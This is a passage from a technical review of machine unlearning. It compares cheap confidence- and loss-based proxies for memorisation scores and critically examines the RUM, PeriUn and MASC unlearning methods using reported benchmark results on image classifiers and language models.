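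| Proxy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small, CIFAR-10 | Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Small, CIFAR-100 | Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | −0.80 | −0.79 | −0.88 | −0.91 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| Mean max confidence | −0.76 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.87 | −0.80 | −0.86 |
| Mean entropy | −0.75 | −0.78 | −0.85 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Mean accuracy | −0.71 | −0.63 | −0.79 | −0.89 | −0.69 | −0.78 |
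| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first four proxies are averages over training. The entropy figures are negative because the formula leaves out the usual minus sign, so a high value means a confident prediction. For holdout retraining, researchers train the finished network a little further on images it has never seen, then measure how much its probabilities for each original training image change. A large change suggests an unusual image, so this proxy rises with memorisation.

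Mean confidence has the strongest correlation in every column, and the correlation is always negative. The images these networks depend on are mostly the ones they were slow to become confident about.

Mean max confidence, which ignores the label, does almost as well. So the ranking seems to mostly reflect how ambiguous an image looks rather than whether its label is wrong, as we might expect in datasets with few labelling errors. Mean accuracy does worst in ViT-Small. Over 30 epochs it can take only 31 values, and a pretrained network gets many images right from early on, so a large share of them probably get the same score.

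The ResNet figures come from the earlier study by Zhao and Triantafillou, so the benchmark doesn't replicate them. For ResNet-50, the memorisation scores came from Feldman and Zhang's networks, while the confidences came from a separately trained one. The correlation was still −0.91, which suggests that the ranking isn't specific to one network.

### What the proxies cost

Zhao and Triantafillou also measured how much computing time each proxy adds to ordinary training. The table gives this time in seconds and as a share of the time to retrain the network once.

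| Proxy | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Share of one retraining | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Share of one retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73 | 17% | 509 | 8% |
| Mean max confidence | 84 | 20% | 549 | 9% |
| Mean entropy | 116 | 27% | 734 | 12% |
| Mean accuracy | 72 | 17% | 441 | 7% |
| Holdout retraining | 69 | 16% | 209 | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 844 | 197% | 15,143 | 243% |

The reported percentages imply that the full memorisation scores took about 4.7 days of computing for ResNet-18 and nearly eight months for ResNet-50. Every proxy takes a tiny fraction of that time. But a company that wants to delete a few photographs will compare a proxy's computing time with that of a single retraining, and loss curvature saves no time by that standard. Its correlation with the memorisation score, 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on CIFAR-100, is also weaker than that of mean confidence.

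Holdout retraining has the weakest correlation in most of the tests, but it is the only one of the six that works on a network whose training nobody recorded. Ravikumar and colleagues note that their cumulative loss needs no extra computation, since training already calculates the loss on every example. But those losses are calculated with weights that change during the epoch, and on altered copies of the images if the developers use them. A separate pass through the data after each epoch avoids both problems and, by Ravikumar and colleagues' way of counting, adds about a third to the computation needed for training.

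### Why the two rankings agree

When networks fit nearly every training example, the memorisation score is roughly 1 minus held-out accuracy, so ranking images by memorisation is much the same as ranking them from lowest to highest held-out accuracy. To match that ranking, mean confidence only has to predict how hard an image would be for a network that had never trained on it. It can do this because the network's early confidence on an image comes mostly from what it learned from other images.

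The agreement should weaken when networks don't fit all their training images, since images they rarely get right even after training have low confidence but little memorisation. Training accuracy also affects how memorisation changes with network size. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated memorisation scores for ResNets with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100, training 400 networks of each size on random 70% subsets of the data. The average score rose up to 20 layers, because training accuracy was rising faster than held-out accuracy. Beyond that, training accuracy had reached about 100% while held-out accuracy kept improving, so the average fell slightly. On ImageNet, their networks never fitted all the training images, and average memorisation rose with size throughout.

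Ravikumar and colleagues found that cumulative loss also tracked memorisation less closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Incomplete fitting may partly explain this, though the two tests also used different network designs.

### Whether the score measures memorisation at all

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, object to using retraining as the standard. They argue that leaving out one image and testing the network on it is like using a validation set of one image, so the score measures how well the network generalises to that image from the rest of the data. Near-duplicates also each get a low score, even if the network has memorised them all.

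Their alternative gives every training image a second label, chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities and fixed for the whole run. An extra output layer learns to predict this label from the network's features, and training it doesn't change the rest of the network. The random label has nothing to do with the picture, so the layer can succeed only if the features keep details that distinguish the image from others. On CIFAR-100, they averaged each image's random-label accuracy over 50 training runs.

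The correlation between random-label accuracy and the memorisation score was 0.08. Separate estimates of random-label accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9, so noise can't explain the low correlation. The two measures describe different properties. The features of an ordinary cat photograph may contain enough detail to identify it, even though the network would recognise the cat just as well without having trained on that photograph.

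For unlearning, the memorisation score is still the more relevant of the two measures, since it estimates what would change if the network had never seen the image. Mean confidence correlates strongly with that score, so it is a good guide to which images the network needs to see to label them correctly. But given this result, the correlation is little evidence of how much detail the network keeps about each image. Becker and colleagues didn't test confidence directly, and its correlation with random-label accuracy can't be worked out from the other two correlations. A proxy that correlates at −0.9 with the memorisation score could correlate with random-label accuracy at anything from about −0.5 to 0.4.

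### Two peaks against one

Two measures can rank examples in nearly the same order even if their scores have very different distributions. Lukasik and colleagues found that memorisation scores cluster near 0 and 1, and that larger networks have more images at both ends. Mean confidence has a single peak, with most images at high values. Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues linked to small margins, also had a very different distribution from the memorisation score.

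This mismatch alone doesn't make the ranking wrong. Suppose four images have memorisation scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.96 and 0.99, and mean confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The rank correlation is −1, but the confidences are evenly spaced, so they don't show the large gap in memorisation between the second and third images. Someone who saw only the confidences and treated every image below 0.75 as memorised would be right only by luck.

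Comparing networks of different sizes is a more serious problem. Lukasik and colleagues tracked each CIFAR-100 image's memorisation score from the smallest ResNet to the largest, ignoring changes of less than 0.1. The score stayed roughly constant for 40% of the images, rose for 30%, rose and then fell for 19%, and fell for 11%. The images with rising scores were often mislabelled, or showed two things that could each have been the label, such as a sunflower with a bee on it.

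Lukasik and colleagues didn't find that mean confidence falls for images whose memorisation scores rise with network size, as it should if it tracked memorisation. A plausible reason is that larger networks fit everything sooner, which raises mean confidence even on images they memorise more. Suppose a small network predicts a mislabelled dog's given label 70% of the time when it trains on the image and 10% of the time when it doesn't, a score of 0.6. A large network might predict that label every time with the image and 5% of the time without it, a score of 0.95. If the large network also fits the dog earlier, mean confidence might rise from 0.3 to 0.4, making the dog look less memorised in the large network even though its score is higher.

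Mean confidence can therefore rank images within one network fairly well and still mislead someone comparing networks. Ravikumar and colleagues say that cumulative loss does capture the two peaks, but the histograms they cite for this show learning time, a separate quantity in their theory. They describe their histograms of cumulative loss as having a long tail.

### Agreement among the most memorised images

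A company choosing which deletions need special care is interested in the few images at the top of the ranking, where two rankings can disagree even if they correlate strongly over the whole dataset. If the two sets of scores were distributed like correlated bell curves, a Spearman correlation of 0.91 in size would mean that a little under 60% of the top 1% in one ranking were also in the top 1% of the other. With a correlation of 0.79, it would be a little under 40%. Memorisation scores don't follow a bell curve, so the true overlap could be higher or lower.

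Ravikumar and colleagues looked at the most memorised images more directly. They compared several proxies with Feldman and Zhang's scores over all the training images, then over only the top 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 50,000 for ImageNet. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line.

| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, most memorised | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, most memorised |
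|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Loss sensitivity measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes, and forgetting frequency counts how often the network gets an image right and later gets it wrong again. Cumulative loss has the highest correlation in every column, but its correlation roughly halves on the most memorised CIFAR-100 images and falls by two thirds on the most memorised ImageNet images.

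Some drop in correlation is inevitable when we keep only a narrow range of one variable, and the difference between scores of 0.93 and 0.97 is no larger than the error in the scores. These figures show that cumulative loss orders images unreliably within the group, but not that it picks the wrong group.

The paper gives more prominence to cosine similarity, which is 0.93 for cumulative loss on the most memorised CIFAR-100 images. Cosine similarity is a poor test of ranking because it doesn't subtract the averages, so any two lists of similar positive numbers score highly. If two images have memorisation scores of 0.9 and 1.0, and a proxy gives them 1.0 and 0.9, the order is wrong but the cosine similarity is 0.994. The similarity also varies with the network. Over all CIFAR-100 images, it is 0.87 for an Inception network in the paper's main comparison, and 0.70 for Inception, 0.73 for MobileNetV2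 and 0.61 for VGG16 in another.

### The end of training against the whole of it

In the Pearson table, loss at the end of training correlates with memorisation at only 0.17 on CIFAR-100, against 0.79 for loss summed over all epochs. Saturation explains most of the gap, because the tiny losses left in a fully fitted network reflect the last stages of training more than how hard each image was to learn. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, at 0.50 against 0.64, as we'd expect if the network there still fits some images poorly at the end.

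Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found the same thing using loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as an image's pixels change. They estimated it by randomly raising or lowering every pixel by a tiny amount and measuring how much the gradient of the loss changed. Averaged over all epochs, curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. An earlier method, which used a single worst-case direction and only the finished network, reached 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

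That method differed in two ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. But Garg and colleagues also compared the scores epoch by epoch. Until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, curvature in a single epoch matched memorisation as well as the running average did. After that the match worsened, particularly without weight decay. Their explanation is that as training keeps widening the gaps between class scores, a small change to the pixels hardly affects the probabilities, so the curvature fades for all images, including the memorised ones.

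Deliberately mislabelled images can test a proxy without memorisation scores. Ravikumar and colleagues changed some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and calculated how often a proxy ranked a mislabelled image as more memorised than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5. With 1% wrong labels, confidence at the end of training scored 0.88 and cumulative loss scored 0.98. With 10% wrong labels, they scored 0.65 and 0.99. Garg and colleagues got 0.82 for final confidence in a similar test with 10% wrong labels, so its performance seems to depend a good deal on how the network was trained.

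A proxy may also disagree with the memorisation score because the score misses some examples. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, as did 36 of the top 60 in CIFAR-100. One CIFAR-100 photograph appears as both "girl" and "baby". Feldman and Zhang's scores didn't pick out these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the thousands of networks used to compute the scores may not have trained long enough to fit the pairs, and that leaving out many images at a time makes the scores less reliable for duplicates.

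### Loss traces and the most exposed images

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, tested whether an image's loss during training can predict which images a strong membership test will expose. They record each image's loss after every epoch and compute the interquartile range, which is the 75th percentile of those losses minus the 25th. The range is close to 0 for an image that the network learns at once, because its loss is near 0 at both percentiles, and wide for an image whose loss falls slowly.

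For some images, this signal gives different results from mean confidence and cumulative loss. The table extends the earlier example of two photographs, one learned after 5 of 100 epochs and the other after 80. Confidence on each photograph is 0.1 until the model learns it and about 1 afterwards.

| Network learns the image after | Mean confidence | Cumulative loss | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
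| 5 epochs | 0.96 | 12 | 0 |
| 50 epochs | 0.55 | 115 | 2.3 |
| 80 epochs | 0.28 | 184 | 0 |
| Never | 0.10 | 230 | 0 |

Cumulative loss ranks the image that the network never learns highest, although the network can't have memorised it. The interquartile range correctly gives that image 0, but it also gives 0 to the image learned after 80 epochs, which is probably memorised. Real losses fall more gradually, so the contrast is smaller. Pollock and colleagues found that several other summaries of the loss trace worked about as well.

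Researchers ran the likelihood-ratio attack on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified 2,435 of the training images. Of the 250 images with the widest interquartile range, 1% of the training set, the attack had identified 92%, compared with about 10% expected for a random choice. Interquartile range did better than loss at the end of training and better than RMIA, a membership test designed to need few comparison models, run with two. The advantage held on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 and for other network designs.

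This is the best evidence so far for a single-network signal among the most affected images, but it is limited. The 250 images only had to fall somewhere in a group almost ten times as large, not be the 250 most exposed. They make up only about 9% of that group, so the result gives little information about the other 2,200 images. The images that the likelihood-ratio attack flags also change between training runs, so a prediction about one network may not hold for the next.

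### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would count how many of the 1% of images with the lowest mean confidence are also in the 1% with the highest memorisation scores. Researchers would need to compute the memorisation scores twice, from separate sets of networks, to see how much the top 1% changes. An overlap of 65% would be nearly as good as retraining if the two sets of scores shared only 70% of their top images, but poor if they shared almost all of them.

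Researchers could also test whether changes in a proxy predict changes in memorisation. They could compute both for networks of several sizes and check, image by image, whether mean confidence falls when the memorisation score rises. The same design would work for comparing training recipes that differ in number of epochs, weight decay, or the use of altered copies of the images. The test should include networks that stop well short of 100% training accuracy, because their memorisation scores depend on more than difficulty, and mean confidence is most likely to fail as a proxy there.

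Retraining many networks is practical on small datasets. The times that Zhao and Triantafillou report imply that one ResNet-18 takes about seven minutes to train on CIFAR-10. Lukasik and colleagues trained 400 networks of each size, which would take about two days at that rate. Even one training run of a language model can require more compute than researchers have, so they would have to use small models and hope that the result carries over to large ones.

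## Using confidence and margin to choose and order data for unlearning

A company that knows the model's confidence on every training image can use it before unlearning starts to decide which of the requested images to unlearn first, which method to use on them, and which to leave alone. For image classifiers, researchers have mostly focused on images with low confidence. A recent procedure for language models instead targets the words that the model predicts too confidently.

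### Unlearning in three groups

In *What makes unlearning hard*, Zhao and colleagues found that most methods struggle more with highly memorised images, but that the best method for one kind of image can be among the worst for another. They therefore proposed RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm), which runs existing methods in sequence:

1. Rank the images in the forget set by memorisation score and split them into low, medium and high groups.
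2. Choose an unlearning method for each group, or use the same one for all.
3. Unlearn the low group, treating the other two groups as retained data for now.
4. Continue from the resulting network with the medium group, then with the high group.

They tested it with four methods:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set only, so that the network gradually loses what it learned from the forget set.
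- L1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.
- NegGrad+ trains on the retain set while raising the loss on the forget set.
- SalUn gives the forget images random labels and trains on them, changing only the weights that matter most for those images.

The forget set held 3,000 images: the 1,000 with the lowest memorisation scores, the 1,000 with scores closest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. On CIFAR-10, unlearning everything in one step gave tug-of-war scores from 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the method. Applying the same method to the three groups in turn raised this to 0.88 to 0.94. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the low group alone, since the network hardly depends on those images, and using fine-tuning for the medium group and SalUn for the high group.

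Part of the improvement seems to come from later steps repairing earlier ones. SalUn lowers accuracy on the low-memorisation group far more than retraining would. Later steps raise it again, presumably because the rest of the data supports the right answers. The order mattered less. With NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, going from low to high memorisation scored 0.92 and the reverse order scored 0.93. The reverse order also came closer to the retrained network in a membership test, with a gap of 0.022 instead of 0.059.

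For these experiments, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings at each step until the accuracy was close to that of a retrained network. This is a fair way to find out what a method can achieve, but a company that already had a retrained network would use it instead of unlearning.

### Mean confidence in place of the memorisation score

RUM is practical only with a proxy for the memorisation score. Zhao and Triantafillou repeated the procedure using mean confidence over training as the proxy. The table gives tug-of-war scores for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, again with 3,000 images to forget. For the middle column, they split the forget set into three random groups to test whether unlearning in steps helps by itself.

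| Method | One step | Three random groups | Three groups by mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.813 | 0.674 | 0.863 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.822 | 0.721 | 0.890 |
| L1-sparse | 0.796 | 0.699 | 0.908 |
| SalUn | 0.633 | 0.603 | 0.656 |

With every method, unlearning the images in random groups worked worse than unlearning them all in one step, so the gain comes from sorting the images and not from unlearning in stages. Random groups plausibly do worse because the network keeps training on the groups it has not yet unlearned. After fine-tuning in random groups, the network classified 84% of the forget set correctly, compared with 64% for the retrained network.

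The sorted version's lead over the one-step version is smaller. Each figure averages three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for all four methods. The evidence is stronger taken together, because the sorted version scored higher in all twelve combinations of method and dataset, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Its gains on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.09 to 0.16.

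The tug-of-war score can also rise while accuracy on new images falls. After one-step fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the network still got 80% of the forget set right, and its accuracy on new images was about 3 points below the retrained network's. Sorting brought forget-set accuracy down to 67%, close to the target of 64%, but left accuracy on new images 9 points below the retrained network's. The score still rose from 0.813 to 0.863. When Zhao and Triantafillou replaced forget-set accuracy in the score with the result of a membership test, one-step fine-tuning scored higher, at 0.880 against 0.857 with sorting.

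They also report that proxies sometimes did better than the memorisation score, but the results aren't directly comparable because each proxy also determined which images went into the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network classified 50% of the forget set correctly when the images were chosen by mean confidence and 63% when they were chosen by holdout retraining. Gains over one-step unlearning are safer to compare. On CIFAR-100 these were 0.05 to 0.07 with memorisation scores and 0.02 to 0.11 with mean confidence, so using the proxy seems to lose little. In their later benchmark, Zhao and colleagues report that RUM also improves on one-step unlearning in vision transformers.

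The procedure is faster than retraining but slower than one-step unlearning. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 took 379 seconds in one step and 853 in three, compared with 6,255 for retraining. Including the time to record mean confidence, the procedure takes about 22% as long as retraining, although a company would have to record it only once for many requests.

The advantage of sorting may not last through many rounds of unlearning. Zhao and Triantafillou used NegGrad+ to unlearn 3,000 images in each of five successive rounds, sorting by holdout retraining and recomputing this proxy every round. On CIFAR-10, the sorted version started at 0.901 and the one-step version at 0.771, but after five rounds they scored 0.893 and 0.890. Each round removed the most unusual images left, so the remaining ones were more alike and sorting them helped less. The five rounds removed a third of the training set,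 and the researchers expect real requests to remove much less.

### Unlearning only the least confident images

A company could skip most of the forget set if the images that a network hardly depends on need no unlearning. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) first compared networks before and after retraining without 3,000 randomly chosen images, which they sorted by the original network's maximum confidence. The images with the highest confidence kept nearly the same confidence after retraining. Confidence changed more for images with lower confidence, and most of the images that the retrained network got wrong had low confidence in the original.

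Their procedure, PeriUn (short for peripheral unlearning), follows from this:

1. Run the forget set through the original network and record the highest probability for each image.
2. Choose a fraction, such as 30%, and find the probability that this share of the images does not exceed.
3. Pass only the images at or below that probability to an existing unlearning method.

The selection needs only the finished network and takes less than five seconds, while a single epoch of SalUn takes between 10 and 71 seconds. Yoo and colleagues argue that ranking images by final confidence is enough to find the vulnerable ones. They didn't compare this with ranking by mean confidence, which is a more reliable guide to memorisation in networks that fit their training data completely.

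*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) divides the forget set into boundary samples, which have large loss gradients, and normal samples, which have small ones. It argues on theoretical grounds that applying the same update to both forgets too little about the boundary samples and too much about the normal ones. The argument assumes that boundary samples are the memorised ones, so it would wrongly count a rare image that the network has fitted well as normal.

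The next table gives the tug-of-war scores, out of 100, for SalUn with different fractions of the forget set. The row for 100% is SalUn without PeriUn. The last row gives the original network's error rate on new images.

| Share of forget set unlearned | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.9 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 76.6 |
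| 30% | 97.6 | 97.8 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| 50% | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| 70% | 97.0 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 96.8 | 94.6 | 89.4 | 74.0 |
| *Test error* | *7.7* | *23.7* | *34.8* | *39.6* |

VGG16, an older convolutional network, gains the most, with its score rising from 74.0 to 96.1. Yoo and colleagues report that the score follows an inverted U as the fraction of images unlearned grows, since unlearning too few leaves too much of what should be forgotten, and unlearning too many damages answers that retraining would have preserved. On CIFAR-10 the smallest fraction tested scored best, so the results show only the falling side of the curve.

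### Where the gain comes from

Nearly all of the VGG16 gain comes from accuracy on the forget set. The retrained network classified 60% of those images correctly. SalUn lowered this to 36%, and with PeriUn it was 63%. Accuracy on the retain set didn't change, and accuracy on new images rose by only 1.3 points.

This suggests a simpler explanation for the inverted U. If a method makes the network misclassify most of the images it treats, we can match any average accuracy by choosing how many images to treat. The best fraction should then be a little above the retrained network's error rate on the forget set. That rate is close to the error rate on new images because the forget set is a random sample. In all four columns, the best fraction is the smallest one tested that exceeds the error rate on new images.

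Unlearning a random half of the forget set might therefore raise the tug-of-war score by a similar amount. Yoo and colleagues varied the fraction and the unlearning method but didn't include this control, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to choosing the least confident images.

The settings for plain SalUn may also have exaggerated the gain from PeriUn. The researchers searched over learning rates from 0.01 to 0.05 and chose the lowest, 0.01, for SalUn on the full forget set with both Tiny-ImageNet networks. An even lower rate might have reduced the excess forgetting without PeriUn.

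Results with other methods fit the idea that PeriUn mainly limits excess forgetting. It raised the scores of plain random labelling, which forgets even more than SalUn does, by 13 to 36 points. Its effect on NegGrad+ ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.3, and it changed the scores of gradient ascent by at most 0.2 points.

A better choice of images probably did little for gradient ascent because, with these settings, it hardly unlearned anything. After gradient ascent, the networks still classified between 97.6% and 99.9% of the forget set correctly, and their scores were about what an untouched network would get. Yoo and colleagues instead suggest that gradient ascent disturbs the whole feature space, so it hardly matters which images it starts from.

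### Choosing the fraction without a retrained network

Unlearning the wrong fraction of the forget set can score worse than leaving PeriUn out. On CIFAR-100, unlearning 10% of the forget set scored 84.1, about 10 points lower than unlearning all of it. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, unlearning 10% scored 80.6 and unlearning 100% scored 89.4. Yoo and colleagues chose their settings by searching with one trained network and one forget set, then used them for all the runs. Tuning the fraction on the tug-of-war score requires a retrained network, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

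The pattern in the table suggests a partial solution for random forget sets. The company could measure the original network's error rate on new images and unlearn a slightly larger share of the forget set than that. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, and the share would need adjusting for methods that forget less aggressively than SalUn.

Real deletion requests are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose 200 customers ask a company to delete their photographs, and most belong to a group that is rare in the training data. The network may misclassify 8% of ordinary new images, but one retrained without these customers might misclassify half of their photographs. A fraction of 10% would then be far too low, and the test error would not reveal this.

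### The images left in place

Leaving confident images alone makes the most sense if the aim is to imitate a retrained network, because forcing a wrong answer on an ordinary cat photo moves the network away from that target. Excess forgetting can also be detected. After SalUn, a membership classifier labeled 92% of the CIFAR-100 forget set as unseen data, compared with 46% for the retrained network. Someone who noticed that a network was unusually unsure about ordinary photographs could guess that their owners had asked for deletion.

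This argument requires that retraining leaves the answers on confident images unchanged, and the evidence for that is mixed. Yoo and colleagues counted how often the PeriUn network and the retrained one differed in whether they got a skipped image right. The two differed on 5% of the skipped images on CIFAR-10, 22% on CIFAR-100, and 22% and 25% for the two networks tested on Tiny-ImageNet. Plain SalUn, which relabels these images, differed from the retrained network on 5%, 27%, 30% and 34% of them, so skipping generally matched retraining more closely than relabelling did. But on three of the four networks, PeriUn still differed from retraining on more than a fifth of the skipped images.

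We can estimate the effect for VGG16, where the best fraction was 50%. The retrained network gets about 75% of the confident half right, so it must get about 44% of the other half right to reach its average of 60%. If the PeriUn network still classifies every skipped image correctly, as the original did, it gets 100% of the confident half right and about 26% of the other half, for an average of 63%. The two averages are close, which produces a high tug-of-war score, but the PeriUn network's accuracy is too high on the confident half and too low on the other.

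The same calculation for CIFAR-10 shows that most of the changes can be among the skipped images even when each one is unlikely to change. The retrained network misclassified about 225 of the 3,000 images. If PeriUn skipped the 2,700 most confident images, roughly 135 of the errors were among them and 90 were among the 300 it treated. Confidence is informative, since a treated image was about six times as likely as a skipped one to be misclassified after retraining, but more of the errors were among the skipped images because there were nine times as many of them.

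Membership tests also detect the skipped images. The table gives the percentage of the forget set that a classifier judged, based on confidence, to be unseen data. The ideal is the retrained network's percentage, not 100%. NegGrad+ is the method that Yoo and colleagues call GAGD.

| Network | Retrained | SalUn | SalUn with PeriUn | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.8 | 23.3 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
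| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 46.1 | 91.8 | 33.8 | 35.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.2 | 96.4 | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 61.4 | 81.7 | 49.8 | 48.6 |

PeriUn brings SalUn much closer to the retrained network, but NegGrad+ is closer still on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18. (Yoo and colleagues credit PeriUn with the best result on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, but their figures contradict this.) In every row, the share of the forget set judged unseen is lower with PeriUn than with the retrained network, so more of the set still looks like training data than it should. We would expect this if the network remains as confident as before on the images PeriUn skipped.

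The test probably understates the problem, because it applies one threshold to all images. A likelihood-ratio test would do better on rare, well-fitted images, which PeriUn is likely to skip. If PeriUn unlearned two of the four photographs in the earlier example, it would choose the mislabelled dog and the duplicated cat. It would skip the rare breed, although the network depends heavily on having trained on that photograph.

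Related images are another difficulty. If a woman asks a company to delete all 40 photographs of her unusual dog, PeriUn may skip nearly all of them, even though a network retrained without the 40 might not recognise the dog. Random forget sets, like the ones Yoo and colleagues used, rarely include every image in such a group.

Someone who asks for deletion may also want more than a network with the right average accuracy. PeriUn does nothing to remove a confident image's effect on the weights, so a company using it would be skipping the image owner's request. The company could reply that a network retrained without the image would behave the same way on it, but it would have to check this against such networks, because high confidence alone doesn't justify the claim. Even a justified reply wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to any trace of their image in the weights.

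### Margins as a stopping rule in language models

With language models, people usually want to stop a model from reciting a text or revealing a fact, so high confidence becomes the target. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, measure how strongly a model prefers the next token of a forget-set passage to its closest rivals. They give the model the true text up to that point and compute a restricted probability, which compares the true token *y* with only the *k* most likely alternatives, the set *S*:

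$$\tilde p = \frac{e^{\beta z_y}}{e^{\beta z_y} + \sum_{v \in S} e^{\beta z_v}}$$

The *z*s are the model's raw scores, and β controls how much weight goes to the strongest rival. The restricted margin is the logit-scaled version of this probability:

$$m = \beta z_y - \log \sum_{v \in S} e^{\beta z_v}$$

Suppose the true token scores 4 and its two closest rivals score 2 and 1, as with cat, dog and fox in the first example. With β = 1, the restricted probability is 0.844 and the margin is 1.69. If the threshold ρ is 0.7, the margin may not exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so this token violates the limit.

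The method, MASC (margin self-correction), then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of passages to forget and a batch to retain.
2. For each token to be forgotten, compute max(0, *m* − 0.85 + η)/η. The buffer η makes the model go slightly past the threshold. With η = 0.25, the token in the example has a loss of 4.4.
3. Add a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retained passages, and update the model.
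4. At intervals, take 8 to 16 other passages from the forget set, find the share of tokens in each whose restricted probability is still above ρ, and average the shares.
5. Stop as soon as the average falls to a chosen tolerance α.

Tokens below the threshold by more than the buffer have zero loss, so they don't affect the update. The method therefore selects high-confidence tokens, whereas PeriUn selects from the low-confidence end. Gradient ascent pushes more weakly on the tokens that the model predicts most confidently, but this method doesn't.

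Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that the margin condition limits a model's chance of reciting a passage exactly. With β = 1, if at least a fraction 1 − α of the passage's tokens each have a restricted probability of at most ρ, the chance of producing the whole passage is at most ρ raised to the number of those tokens. For a 20-token answer with ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.475, at least 11 tokens must meet the condition, so the limit is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%.

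The guarantee covers only passages that meet the condition, but the stopping rule uses an average over a small sample. If half the passages had no violations and the other half had violations at 95% of their tokens, the average would be 47.5% and the method would stop, even though the model might still be able to recite the second half. The limit also doesn't apply to the same fact stated in different words, as the researchers acknowledge.

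The method was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned the material. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of them. The MUSE tests use news articles and the Harry Potter books. All figures in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained | After MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: overlap with answers to forget | 97.6 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
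| TOFU: probability of answers to forget | 99.0 | 14.8 | 32.8 |
| TOFU: general usefulness on retained data | 62.8 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
| News: reciting text to forget | 57.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 |
| News: knowledge to forget | 66.5 | 32.6 | 19.4 |
| News: knowledge to keep | 54.9 | 55.3 | 23.1 |
| Books: reciting text to forget | 99.7 | 14.5 | 0.9 |
| Books: knowledge to forget | 47.1 | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| Books: knowledge to keep | 69.1 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

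On the books, the model's knowledge of both the material to be forgotten and the material to be kept was close to the retrained model's. On the news articles, it lost more than half of the knowledge it should have kept. In both MUSE tests it reproduced much less text than the retrained model did, which can still reproduce some of a text it never saw by predicting ordinary phrases. The margin condition doesn't distinguish a phrase that any model would predict from one that the model learned from the passage.

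MASC's clearest advantage is speed. It took 88 seconds on TOFU, against 305 to 983 for six other methods, and 65 seconds on the books, against 290 to 2,648. Part of the speedup comes from training only small added modules, but MASC still took only 141 seconds on TOFU when the researchers updated the whole model.

The stopping rule removes the need to test many saved versions of the model, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. Di Gennaro and colleagues used 47.5% for TOFU, 55% for the news articles and 10% for the books, along with different values of ρ and *k*. These settings vary so much that a company with a new kind of data could hardly guess them, and PeriUn's fraction is hard to choose for the same reason.

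What the count means also depends on *k*. As *k* grows, more competing tokens enter the sum and the margin shrinks, even if the model's score for the true token stays the same. On TOFU, increasing *k* from 10 to 1,000 made the method stop after 74 steps instead of 82, and the overlap with the answers to forget rose from 30 to 64.

The violation count doesn't seem to measure forgetting in general, either. Two other unlearning methods reduced the model's ability to give the forgotten answers, but the count stayed near its starting value over the same amount of forget-set training. The count is useful for deciding when to stop a method that directly lowers it, but someone using it to judge a different method could wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

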